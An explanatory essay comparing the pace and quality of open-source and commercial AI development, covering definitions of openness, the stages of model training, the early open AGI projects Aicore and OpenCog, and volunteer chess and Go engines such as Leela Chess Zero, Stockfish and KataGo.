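# Open-source and commercial AI development compared: speed, quality and who gets there first

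## What counts as an open project, and what pace and quality mean

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use, change and share. Volunteers and companies have built operating systems, web browsers and programming languages this way for decades, and they build much of the software for training AI the same way. An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers it learns in training. Models are harder to classify because a developer can publish the weights alone, publish everything that went into them, or publish nothing and sell access. Developers also differ in who pays for their work, and they range from hobbyists on donated computers to some of the largest companies in the world.

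People who plan for or forecast advanced AI often contrast "open" projects with commercial laboratories. A common view is that open projects are slower but less sloppy, and that commercial ones have more resources. The view is plausible. Volunteers work in their spare time, have no launch date to meet and let anyone inspect their work. A company can hire full-time engineers and buy thousands of chips, but it is also racing rivals to market. Testing the view requires first sorting the projects called "open", because they have very little in common.

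### Four groups of developers

Two facts about a developer bear most directly on its speed and care: who pays the people, and what outsiders get at the end.

| Group | Who pays | What outsiders get | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer projects | Contributors give their time; donors may lend computers or award grants | Usually weights, data and code | Masakhane, a grassroots network that builds datasets and models for African languages |
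| Salaried nonprofit and academic teams | Donors, governments and universities | Often weights, data, code and records of training | The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), maker of the Olmo models |
| Companies that release weights | Investors and customers | Weights, usually without the training data | DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company |
| Companies that keep their weights | Investors and customers | Use of the model through the company's service | Anthropic, maker of the Claude models |

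The table sorts releases better than organisations, because an organisation can combine features of different categories. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects and found several such combinations. Bielik, a family of Polish-language models, has about 100 active community members on Discord, but the founders of its parent foundation make the critical training decisions, and a public supercomputing centre supplies the machines. OpenAI keeps its leading models closed, but in August 2025 it released the weights of two others, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b.

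The first three groups are all called "open source", but their resources differ greatly. Huang (2023), in *Open-source Language Models*, found that the developers with the most reasons to publish their work generally had the fewest resources. Volunteer and nonprofit teams depended on sponsors for computing and kept losing engineers to industry. The popular open models mostly come from better-funded developers. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, reported that one of Meta's Llama models had about 6 million downloads in May 2025, compared with 900,000 for Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, and 29,000 for an Ai2 model. A headline that open models are catching up may therefore describe the work of well-paid company engineers rather than volunteers.

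### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under it, anyone may use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. People need the right materials to do these things, so the definition also lists what a developer must provide:

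- the weights and other parameters;
- the complete code used to train and run the system;
- information about the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) points out that a developer can meet the third requirement without publishing all the data. That was the most contentious part of the drafting.

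Few well-known models qualify. Volunteers reviewed 13 systems whose makers called them open, and the Open Source Initiative listed five models that passed: EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, Google's T5, and Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral lacked required components. Meta rejected the definition immediately, according to SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024). BLOOM, which more than 1,000 volunteers helped to build, would have needed a different licence to pass. The definition covers what a developer releases, not who did the work, so Google's model could meet it when the best-known volunteer model did not. The definition therefore cannot replace the four groups.

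Usage has moved away from the standard. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and found that the share going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Half of the ten most-used models in a 2026 Mozilla report carry a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, but the Initiative warns in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that this does not mean they meet the AI definition.

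Two narrower terms avoid most of the confusion. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. *The ATOM Report* (2026) calls this the most precise term for models on Hugging Face, whatever their licence. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and training records. Many models fall in between. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025), who run the European Open Source AI Index, grade each model on 15 features of availability, documentation and access. In the index's August 2026 edition, Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus rank near the top, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 rank well below them.

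### How developers make a model

These models are mostly large language models, which contain billions or trillions of weights. Developers build them in stages that have very different requirements.

The first is pretraining. The developer feeds the model a huge amount of text and has it predict the next token (a word or part of a word). After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right prediction more likely. The resulting base model has learned grammar and a great deal of knowledge, but when a user wants an answer, it tends to continue the text instead.

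Pretraining is where most of the money has traditionally gone. BLOOM's final run used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for three and a half months, and Huang cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. Pretraining also requires scarce skills, because engineers must split one calculation across hundreds or thousands of chips and keep it running when hardware fails. A member of BLOOM's training team told Huang that inexperience was their biggest obstacle.

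The next step is fine-tuning, in which the developer collects examples of requests with good answers and continues training the model on them. This can take very little compute. The academic group behind Vicuna, a 2023 chatbot, fine-tuned one of Meta's models on 70,000 conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, using eight A100 chips for one day. BLOOM's final run used about 5,000 times as many chip-days, partly because BLOOM is some 13 times larger, but mostly because Vicuna started from a model that Meta had already pretrained.

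In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and a scorer rates them. The scorer may be a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that scored well. The developer must pay for the computing to generate the answers and needs skill to design a scorer that the model cannot satisfy by cheating. Tan and colleagues observe that companies tend to keep their data and methods for these later stages private, even when they publish the weights.

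Much of this can be copied. Anyone can download published weights, so one expensive training run may serve thousands of later projects. Datasets are just as easy to reuse. After the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released a fine-tuning dataset, outside developers used it on more than 130 models within three months. Know-how spreads through documents such as the 114-page logbook that Meta published with its OPT model in 2022, which recorded hardware failures and attempted repairs day by day. Developers can even train on a closed model's answers, a technique called distillation. Vicuna is an early example. Computing time can't be copied, so a team that wants a new base model, rather than a variant of an existing one, has to find the chips for another pretraining run.

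### Many eyes and late projects

Software engineers were arguing about the value of adding people to a project long before language models existed. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks drew on his experience managing IBM's OS/360 operating system. His best-known conclusion is that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

In an example from Brooks, three programmers have a job that should take four months, but the first month's share takes them two. Nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original programmers spends the third month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. That leaves at least seven person-months of work for five people to do in one month, and the manager must also divide the job again. The project ends up as late as if nobody had joined.

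Communication also becomes harder as a team grows. If everyone on a team of *n* people must coordinate with everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 3 for three people, 45 for ten and 4,950 for a hundred. Brooks wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that some work, such as picking cotton, can be divided perfectly among any number of people, but that programming is far from perfectly divisible.

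In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) drew a more hopeful lesson from Linux, an operating system that thousands of part-time programmers had built over the internet. He calls a project a cathedral if a small group builds it in isolation and releases it when it is ready, and a bazaar if its developers release early and often and accept contributions from anyone. His central claim is that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Users run a program in many different settings, so together they encounter more of its faults. Those who can read the code may also identify the faulty line or send a fix with the bug report.

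Raymond also argued that Brooks's formula assumes everybody talks to everybody, whereas an open project typically has a core of one to three developers and a "halo" of hundreds who deal only with the core. His own mail program, fetchmail, had 287 people on its testers' list in November 2000. Because everything passed through him, only 287 pairs of people had to coordinate, compared with 41,328 if all 288 people, including him, had needed to coordinate with one another.

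The arrangement works only if the job can be divided into parts. University course notes titled *The Cathedral and The Bazaar* summarise the argument of Nikolai Bezroukov, a critic of the essay, who suggested that the core of an operating system may simply be a collection of small parallel problems. He noted that major changes to Linux, such as a new process scheduler, did take a lot of communication. Raymond conceded in *Necessary Preconditions for the Bazaar Style* that people can test, debug and improve a program in the bazaar style, but that it would be very hard to start one that way, so contributors need a program that already runs.

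Both points carry over to AI. Strangers can easily share the work of collecting text, labelling examples, writing tests and adapting a finished model to a new language. More than 3,000 people contributed to Aya, a project for 101 languages run by the nonprofit arm of the company Cohere. Pretraining is much harder to share. Each adjustment of the weights depends on the one before, so a team cannot split the run into independent pieces and has to settle most of the plan in advance. Linåker and colleagues found that core teams also did most of the later training themselves, and that outsiders rarely contributed to EleutherAI's training software because few had the expertise. The base model is therefore like the working program that Raymond said a project needs before bazaar-style development can begin. Pooled training is an attempt to share pretraining itself, by joining many owners' computers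 over the internet for a single run.

The "many eyes" argument is also harder to apply to models, because a programmer can find a faulty line by reading code, but nobody can find a fault by reading billions of weights. Outsiders can test an open-weight model and report that it fails, but they often need the training data and code to find out why. One group of researchers found that certain tokens make language models misbehave, partly because those tokens had hardly appeared in training. That explanation is far easier to check on a model with a public training set, and an Ai2 developer told Linåker and colleagues that the finding had helped improve Ai2's own models. Raymond's argument should therefore favour fully open models more than open-weight ones.

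### Lag and sloppiness

The usual measure of pace is lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open one reaching it. If a closed model first solves 80% of a set of programming tasks in January and an open model does in September, the lag on that test is eight months. Lag differs from the gap in scores on a given day. The Mozilla report puts open models within 3% of closed ones by some measures, which could mean a lag of weeks or of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising.

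Lag varies with the test, and the lag of a rich company's open-weight model doesn't show how far behind volunteers are. Lag also doesn't distinguish imitation from original work. A team that distils a closed model may match it within months without having had any means of getting there first. Lag can't be measured for a project that pursued a goal no closed model had reached. The nearest substitute is the time between the project's announced plan and a working system.

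Quality is harder to define. Sloppiness here means avoidable faults in code, data, testing, documentation or safeguards. Faults that come from a lack of resources don't count. A small model that fails a difficult exam may still be the careful work of a team with few chips, while a developer who leaves the exam questions in the training data has been sloppy, however high the model scores. Missing documentation also counts, and it is common in open projects. Most of the volunteers who checked those 13 self-described open systems for the Open Source Initiative could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents.

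Counts of known faults can mislead, because outsiders can search public code and data for faults but can only observe how a closed model behaves. A long list of reported bugs may mean that the developers were careless, or that many people have checked the project.

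## The first open-source AGI projects: Aicore and OpenCog

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do most of the intellectual work a person can. Two open-source projects set out to build one long before any company had a system worth copying, so the way to judge their pace is to compare the founders' plans with what they had some years later. Aicore was planned around 2000 for a small American nonprofit and never got past that stage. OpenCog has been under development since 2008.

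### The Plan to Singularity

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) made the case for Aicore in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he posted to several mailing lists on 1 January 2000, when he was 20. By "Singularity" he meant the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He hoped to achieve this with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved abilities to redesign itself again.

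He expected nanotechnology to make possible a war that could wipe out humanity, and he wanted AI to arrive first, by 2010 at the latest and preferably by 2005. He hoped to meet this deadline by making the project open source. He thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and that a team working alone would use up its money writing and debugging basic tools. Drawing on Raymond's essay about Linux, he argued that a good enough idea attracts more programmers to an open project, while each good idea in a closed project takes up more staff time.

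Yudkowsky rejected venture capital for the same reason. Founding a company would take years, and investors would probably insist on a proprietary design. That would mean "ten full-time developers instead of one full-time developer and a thousand volunteers", which he thought was probably a net loss.

He did not want to rely on idealism to bring in the thousand. Aicore was meant to be shared infrastructure, like the protocols underlying the web, and companies would build products on it. Each product would add a module for reasoning about one subject, such as cash flow or computer code. The earliest products would help programmers find bugs, which would give businesses a reason to use Aicore and improve it.

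The work was to go roughly in this order:

1. Flare, a new programming language, would store programs and data in the same format, XML, so that software could easily annotate, read and change other software.
2. Aicore One would provide a basic reasoning framework, with modules that people wrote by hand.
3. Later versions would share what they learned over the internet, and AI would learn to understand and optimise its own code.
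4. A research team would turn the best version of Aicore into the seed AI and, if necessary, rent a supercomputer to run it.

Yudkowsky hoped to release Flare within six months to a year. He thought Aicore would do something impressive two or three years after he handed Flare over to others, and would have few users before the fourth year. That left six years for everything else. He called all these times wild guesses.

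The same document contains strong doubts about doing any of this cheaply. Yudkowsky thought that a project run in someone's spare time depended too much on what happened in the leader's life, and he wanted paid staff at the centre. He also accepted that volunteers would come only once there was something they could run. His rough funding levels show how much he expected to need:

| Funding | What he expected it to support |
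|---|---|
| None | A few part-time volunteers and slow progress |
| $100,000 to $1 million | One or two projects, with at least two full-time developers |
| About $10 million | Full-time development teams, paid writers and an office |
| $100 million to $1 billion or more | The seed AI, possibly before the deadline |

He guessed that about $100,000 would be enough to start, with $300,000 available to keep two programmers going for three years. But he did not think two programmers were likely to reach the goal, "much less a shoestring volunteer operation". The thousand volunteers were supposed to multiply the work of a paid core but could not replace it. He suspected that the final stage would need a centralised team anyway.

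### What happened to Flare and Aicore

In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, large parts of the plan were declared obsolete that September. Yudkowsky had argued for open source because he thought the job was so large. In a note at the top of the document, he explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it would take fewer resources. A private research team would design it instead, with the open-source strategy as a fallback.

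Flare continued as a side project but was short of people from the start. In April 2001 Adrian Tymes, a programmer, wrote to a mailing list that he had offered to help implement part of the plan and that Yudkowsky had asked him to wait for some notes. In the same thread, *Making HAL Your Pal*, Yudkowsky (2001) answered that Flare could not begin without at least one full-time person to run it. The institute's only full-time worker was busy with "Friendly AI", the theory of how to make a powerful AI benevolent. Atkins (2001) added that the institute would consider a full-time volunteer and had no plans to rely on Flare.

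Somebody has to write the specification and brief the newcomers, as in Brooks's example of the late project, but the comparison of ten developers with a thousand volunteers leaves this work out. The exchange shows that all of it fell on one person here, so even a single willing programmer had to wait.

Three months later, Yudkowsky (2001) announced the formal launch of Flare as an open-source project led by Dmitriy Myshkin. The Flare Project listed five team members, including Yudkowsky. The Singularity Institute (2001) said on its project page that the team was still working on the design and hoped to write its first line of code in late August. By then the plan was more than a year and a half old, and its most optimistic estimate had been a public release within six months of starting. The institute already expected to write its AI prototype in an existing language, Python.

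The institute cancelled Flare in 2003, apparently without producing a usable language. Besides staffing, the choice of XML may have been a problem. People objected to it because programs written directly in XML are long and hard to read. Yudkowsky replied that Flare needed XML's tree structure, which makes it easy to attach notes, and that programmers would normally write in a more convenient notation. Without a finished language, nobody could test the idea.

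Aicore never got past the planning stage. Emerson (2004) reported in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's bulletin, that the institute was not yet ready to start building AI and had two confirmed members of a development team. Donors had given about $9,000 in March and April, and the institute was looking for matching funds for a $10,000 appeal to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary. These sums are at the low end of Yudkowsky's funding scale.

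Money was only part of the reason for the delay. By 2004 the institute had a policy of not starting a project that might endanger humanity until it had proved that the net result would be good. The nonprofit was deliberately going slowly for the sake of safety, which fits half of the common view about open projects. But the caution came from the staff's beliefs about AI, and they had already given up the open-source method when they adopted the policy.

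### OpenCog and its missing $25 million

Yudkowsky's April 2001 email also mentions Webmind, a company whose co-founder Ben Goertzel had asked him how to make its AI friendly. Yudkowsky wrote a paper on the question in about a week, and then Webmind collapsed. At some point between 1998 and 2001, the company had a 45-person AGI research team. Goertzel kept refining the same basic design, first at a smaller company called Novamente and then also through OpenCog, an open-source project he co-founded in 2008 using earlier code.

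OpenCog is built around the Atomspace, a network that stores knowledge. One node might stand for "cat" and another for "animal", with a link recording that a cat is a kind of animal. Links can also connect to other links, so the network can represent statements about statements. Programs for reasoning and learning all work on this network, and Goertzel's design, CogPrime, specifies how they should combine to produce general intelligence. His intermediate goal was an "AGI toddler", a robot or virtual character that could respond sensibly when asked, for example, to build something surprising out of blocks.

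In October 2010, Goertzel had just finished a 900-page book on the design with his colleagues. He estimated that reasonably fast progress would take 33 people: ten AI programmers, five engineers to make the software run well on many machines, five people for robotics, five for the virtual world, and eight for testing, documentation, administration and management. At an average of $130,000 each, they would cost $4.3 million a year. Computers and an office brought the total to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. Working in a cheaper country such as Brazil or China would roughly halve that.

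Goertzel intended to pay everyone on the list close to a market salary. He wanted experienced people, many of whom had families to support. He also wanted about half of them to have worked on OpenCog or Novamente, because newcomers would otherwise take too long to get up to speed. The code was open to anyone, but few people could do the central work, and most of them needed a salary.

OpenCog was nearly certain to get funding for a handful of full-time people for about two years, but this was not yet final. It also had some graduate students at Xiamen University and whatever work Novamente could fit into its contracts. This made it a mixture of a volunteer project, an academic one and a small company's sideline. Goertzel wrote that without the money it was still advancing, but "much more slowly and erratically".

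The contracts also affected what got built. Goertzel estimated that his colleagues had implemented perhaps 40% of CogPrime, depending on how one measured it, and warned that 40% of a brain does not have 40% of a brain's abilities. Beyond the core infrastructure, they had largely chosen the parts that were useful for Novamente's customers, which were not necessarily the parts most important for AGI. Customers pay developers to improve a component they need, but not to connect it to components that don't exist yet.

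Goertzel described funding as a chicken-and-egg problem. Several wealthy people had told him they would fund the work if they were confident it would succeed. But a prospective donor who consulted a university expert would probably hear that human-level AI was centuries away, and few would read 900 pages to form their own opinion. Goertzel concluded that he needed a demonstration as startling as Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and that he would have to build it without the money it was meant to attract.

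### Goertzel and Hibbard on openness

*Transparent AGI* (2016) was Goertzel's fullest defence of open development. He and Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had presented a paper on open-source AI at the first AGI conference in 2008, had recently published an article and a petition in favour of transparent AI. Readers had objected mainly that malicious people could use open AGI and that large companies would buy any small group that made progress.

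Goertzel responded to the worry about companies by saying that some developers can't be bought, either because they are already rich, like the founders of OpenAI, or because they are idealists, like those of OpenCog. If such people made enough progress to start a movement, it might overtake the large companies, as Linux had in some respects done in operating systems, though he called the analogy inexact. OpenAI now keeps its leading models closed, and Goertzel had noticed early on that it had made no long-term commitment to openness.

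The comparison with Linux depends on what kind of software AGI is. Goertzel wrote that commercial developers have done better at refining user interfaces, while open projects have done well at kernels, the core of an operating system that manages memory and hardware. He thought AGI was more like a kernel, because progress requires deep technical expertise. An AGI must also adapt to human peculiarities, but he expected it to learn these through difficult algorithms, so programmers would not have to do the interface-like work of coding them one by one.

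The analogy is reasonable for expertise but weaker for how a project begins. The Linux developers knew what a kernel had to do because earlier operating systems had one, and contributors could soon run the new kernel and see whether it worked. OpenCog's developers had no working mind to imitate, and a contributor could improve a component without learning whether the whole design was sound. Goertzel's observation that big open-source projects are generally of very high quality has a similar limitation, because projects that fail to attract contributors don't become big.

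Goertzel reports that Hibbard connected the question of openness with how AGI will work. If AGI rests on one fairly simple trick that would give anyone who knew it a dramatic advantage, there is a reasonable argument for keeping the trick secret, provided that one trusts the people who hold it. Secrecy would achieve less if AGI instead emerges from many different components after years of gradual improvement, since employees change jobs and the design would leak. It would also do more harm, because it would keep outside specialists from improving parts of the system that no company had a commercial reason to perfect.

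The same consideration had decided the matter for Yudkowsky in 2000. He favoured openness while he thought a mind was too big for one team to build, and switched to favouring a private team once he thought it might be smaller. The choice between open and closed development therefore depended on a guess about the design that neither project could check.

Hibbard also warned that the public might see a closed commercial AGI as a tool for manipulating them on behalf of a small elite, and that hackers might attack it. Goertzel added that a secret military AGI could set off an arms race. He granted that open release made it more likely that a malicious group would obtain an AGI. But he thought that a wider range of contributors would produce a more robust and beneficial system, and that a company's commercial goals could lead its staff to overlook promising directions and risks. He acknowledged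 that he had no decisive proof of this. He was more confident that the supposedly decisive argument for secrecy ignores how openness affects the kind of AGI that people build.

### The Hyperon rewrite

OpenCog's developers later began to rebuild the system under the name Hyperon. *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"*, a 2021 paper on Hyperon's new programming language, describes part of the community as working on Hyperon while the existing code, now called OpenCog Classic, was still used for practical purposes. The project's few developers therefore had two systems to support.

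Hyperon keeps the Atomspace but changes how programs use it. In OpenCog Classic, developers had gradually extended a tool for finding patterns in the network until it could also transform the network while it searched. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes the main new ingredient as a language called MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. A MeTTa program is itself part of the network, so other programs can examine and rewrite it with the same operations they use on knowledge. The Singularity Institute had launched Flare for a similar purpose, because Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be able to read and change its own code. More than 20 years later, OpenCog was still building a language for this.

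Hyperon's early test version (alpha) came out in November 2025. As of 2026, Hyperon is a foundation developers can use to try to build AGI. The toddler-level AI that Goertzel had hoped to produce within five years of full funding has not appeared.

### Too little money, or a design that would not have worked

Lack of money slowed OpenCog down. A handful of people cannot write software as fast as 33, and paying customers diverted some of their effort to other goals. The sum was also small by later standards, since training GPT-4 alone cost more than four times as much, on Sam Altman's figure. But Goertzel's account of the project's finances dates from 2010, so it cannot explain the following 15 years on its own.

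It is much less certain that money would have produced AGI. Goertzel was confident in the design but acknowledged that several research problems, each big enough for a doctoral thesis, remained unsolved. Webmind, an earlier and better-staffed attempt, had also failed to build a human-level system. If it kept its 45 researchers for three full years, they put in about 135 person-years, compared with 165 in the 2010 budget. Goertzel later said the lessons included what not to do. Webmind's failure is evidence that more staff alone would not have been enough, but not strong evidence, because the design was younger then and computers were much slower.

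Openness is hard to blame for OpenCog's failure to reach AGI. Goertzel also pursued versions of the same design at Webmind, a company with a large team, and at a small company, and neither reached AGI. Nobody built Aicore, so there is even less evidence about its design.

The large language models that have since advanced fastest came from a different approach, pretraining on text, in which programmers do not specify how a model's reasoning parts should fit together. Their success shows that there were other ways to make progress than CogPrime, but not that a complete CogPrime would have failed. Language models can also show results earlier, because a small one can do a little of what a large one does, and a developer can use it to argue for a bigger budget. Goertzel expected the important abilities to appear only when most of his components were working together, so donors could learn very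 little from a disappointing partial system about whether the finished one would work.

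## Volunteer chess and Go programs after AlphaZero

Unlike OpenCog's developers, hobbyists who write chess and Go programs had a working example to follow. In October 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind described a new way of training such programs and showed that it worked. DeepMind did not release the trained weights, so volunteers had to repeat the training themselves. In May 2019 their chess program won the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a leading computer chess contest.

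### How DeepMind's programs learned

Early versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by studying human games. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only from games against itself, a method known as self-play. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that after three days of training, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the world number one.

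In December 2017 DeepMind extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) under the name AlphaZero. The program contains a neural network that takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. Training repeats four steps:

1. The network suggests moves. Its weights are random at first, so the early suggestions are worthless.
2. A tree search improves on the suggestions. The program explores likely moves, the replies to them and the replies to those, and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. AlphaZero did this 800 times before each move. The search returns most often to moves that keep turning out well, so its visit counts are a better guide than the network's first guess.
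3. The program chooses a move according to the visit counts. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's suggestions closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then plays the next games.

For each position, the adjustment tries to reduce this quantity:

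(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

Here *z* is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's estimate of it. For each move, *π* is the share of the search's visits it received and *p* is the probability the network gave it. If the search spent 70% of its visits on a move the network had given a 20% probability, training raises that probability. The last term penalizes large weights (*θ*).

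In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's AI chips, to play the self-play games and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network. The chess run took nine hours and produced 44 million games, which a single first-generation TPU would have needed about five years to play.

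AlphaZero was stronger after four hours of training than Stockfish, the open-source program that had won TCEC in 2016. In a 100-game match, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but its network was much better at choosing which ones to examine.

### Why strangers could share the work

The fourth step of self-play is as hard to divide as the pretraining of a language model, but it is a small part of the work. Almost 99% of the TPUs that DeepMind used for AlphaZero were playing games, and the games don't depend on one another. A volunteer's computer can download the current network, play a game without contacting another computer, and send back the record. Slow computers send fewer games but don't delay the fast ones, and switching a machine off loses at most an unfinished game. Pooled training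 of language models is harder because the computers have to exchange far more data.

Volunteers also needed almost no skill. Windows users could join Leela Zero, the first large volunteer effort to repeat AlphaGo Zero, by downloading a program and starting it, according to the project page. The program played games and uploaded each result to the server until the user closed the window. Brooks's warning about adding people to a late project hardly applies here, because nobody has to brief the newcomers and they don't have to coordinate with each other. A few developers still had to write the software, choose the settings and run the training.

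### Leela Zero and the 1,700-year estimate

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had already written chess and Go programs, started Leela Zero. In *Zero performance*, a mailing list post written two days after DeepMind's announcement, Pascutto (2017) estimated that repeating the work on his own computer would take about 1,700 years. DeepMind's system needed 0.4 seconds to choose a move in self-play, while his computer, which had one of the best consumer graphics cards, would need about 9.3 seconds. He multiplied the 9.3 seconds by an assumed 200 moves per game and by DeepMind's 29 million games.

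He wanted to organise a shared effort, but expected perhaps 10 people to join, or 80 "if we're very lucky". With that many people, the work would still take 20 to 170 years. He asked someone to tell him he had missed a factor of 100.

Nobody found a mistake of that size, but another programmer, Álvaro Begué, suggested starting with a smaller problem. A network with half as many layers, each half as wide, needs about an eighth of the computation. Pascutto thought that 400 search steps per move might be enough instead of 1,600, which would cut the total computation by a factor of 32. Ten people could then get some results within a few months. If the project kept its games, it could later use them to train a bigger network, so little of the early work would be wasted.

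Pascutto also calculated that playing games would take much longer than training. His graphics card could train a new version of the full-sized network every 4.5 hours, but would need 8.5 days to test it over 400 games. One person could therefore handle the training if many others supplied games.

He released the program on 25 October 2017, a week after DeepMind's announcement. Some of the computing came indirectly from large companies, because volunteers ran the software on free trials of Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

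Bugs slowed Leela Zero's learning during the first 10% to 15% of its run, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the paper on a later Go program called KataGo. But Leela Zero's developers also corrected a flaw in DeepMind's published design that had made it slightly easier for the network to detect the edge of the board when playing Black than when playing White.

A paid team at Facebook was working on the same problem. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) presents Facebook's program as the first open-source Go program to show convincingly superhuman play. Facebook trained it on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks. Leela Zero's last networks were much stronger, but Wu notes that Leela Zero had at times trained on games played by Facebook's networks. Leela Zero's final strength is therefore not purely the volunteers' achievement.

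### Leela Chess Zero

Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, adapted Leela Zero to chess and announced Leela Chess Zero on 9 January 2018, five weeks after the AlphaZero paper. In April the program entered TCEC's lowest division, where it lost 25 of its 28 games and won only one, because the opposing program crashed.

By late August the volunteers had played about 67 million games. The best series of networks, trained on 52 million of them, had almost stopped improving, so the developers started again from random weights with different settings and two minor bugs fixed. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 training* (2018) warned contributors that a run takes months, and that anyone who expected hours was thinking of AlphaZero, which had "huge hardware". DeepMind could test a new setting and see the result the next day, while the same experiment could take the volunteers months. This probably slowed them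 more than any shortage of ideas.

In December 2018 DeepMind published a fuller paper on AlphaZero with details it had previously held back, and Leela's developers soon used them to make their program stronger and its training more efficient. In February 2019 Leela lost the TCEC final to Stockfish, 50.5 to 49.5.

For the next final, the team used a network that a volunteer known as jhorthos had refined separately from the main run. Leela Chess Zero's *Competition Season!* (2019) estimated that it was 35 Elo points stronger than the network that had narrowly lost. Elo is the usual measure of playing strength, and a lead of 35 points means an expected score of about 55%. The final began on 10 May 2019, and Haworth and Hernandez's *TCEC15* (2019) reports that Leela won it by 53.5 to 46.5, with 14 wins, 7 losses and 79 draws. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, congratulated the team and its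 community.

The season ended on 28 May 2019, nearly 18 months after the AlphaZero paper and 16 and a half months after Linscott's announcement. The lag in playing strength was probably shorter than 18 months, because Leela beat a 2019 version of Stockfish and AlphaZero had beaten an older one. The two matches also used different hardware and time limits, and Leela never played AlphaZero. Go has no equally clear date, because AlphaGo Zero never competed against the open programs.

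Volunteers might have taken far longer to discover AlphaZero's method themselves, or never found it, because somebody would first have had to use years of computing time without knowing whether it would work.

### Fishtest and Stockfish's return

Stockfish is also a volunteer project. Anyone can propose a change to its code. Since 2013 the developers have used Fishtest, a system Linscott created, to decide which changes to keep. Volunteers' computers play the current version against a copy with the proposed change.

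Most useful changes to a program this strong improve it only slightly. A gain of 2 Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to about 50.3%, or 29 extra points in 10,000 games, and luck can easily shift the total by that much. A developer who trusted the result of a few hundred games would often accept changes that made the program worse.

Fishtest therefore uses a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses, such as that a change adds nothing or that it adds 2 Elo points. As games finish, the server calculates how likely the results would be under each hypothesis. With a permitted error rate of 5% in each direction, it accepts the change once the results are 19 times as likely if it adds 2 points as if it adds nothing, and rejects it once the reverse is true. Bad changes tend to fail quickly, so most of the computing time can go to close cases, which may take tens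 of thousands of games.

A change meant to improve play normally has to pass a test in fast games and then another in slower ones. A useless change has about a 5% chance of passing each test, so it has roughly a 1 in 400 chance of passing both.

Like other open projects, Stockfish receives code from strangers. The test lets its maintainers judge a change without having to trust its author or guess whether the idea will help, though they still read the code. Bugs that weaken play tend to show up as lost games before maintainers accept the change. This is a stronger safeguard than having many people read the code, but it works only for faults that affect results. It can also miss a weakness that both versions share, since neither may be able to exploit it.

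In 2020 Stockfish's developers adopted NNUE, a small kind of neural network that Yu Nasu had invented for shogi in 2018. A move changes only a few squares, so the program can reuse most of the network's first calculation instead of repeating it. This made the network fast enough for Stockfish to judge positions with it while still searching millions of positions per second on an ordinary processor.

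Leela won the TCEC title again in April 2020. Stockfish took it back later that year, while still using hand-written rules to judge positions. It then added a neural network, NNUE, and won the October final by 54.5 to 45.5, so the network widened a lead that Stockfish had already regained. Leela has since won some smaller events but has not beaten Stockfish in another TCEC final.

### KataGo

David Wu designed KataGo to reduce the computing power needed for self-play training. Its main run took 19 days on at most 28 V100 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. KataGo then won all three of its 400-game matches against Facebook's Go program, taking between 60% and 64% of the games. Facebook's program had used 74 years of GPU time, roughly 50 times KataGo's total of about 1.4 years. Wu also estimated, from a rougher comparison, that KataGo's training was about 10 times as efficient as Leela Zero's.

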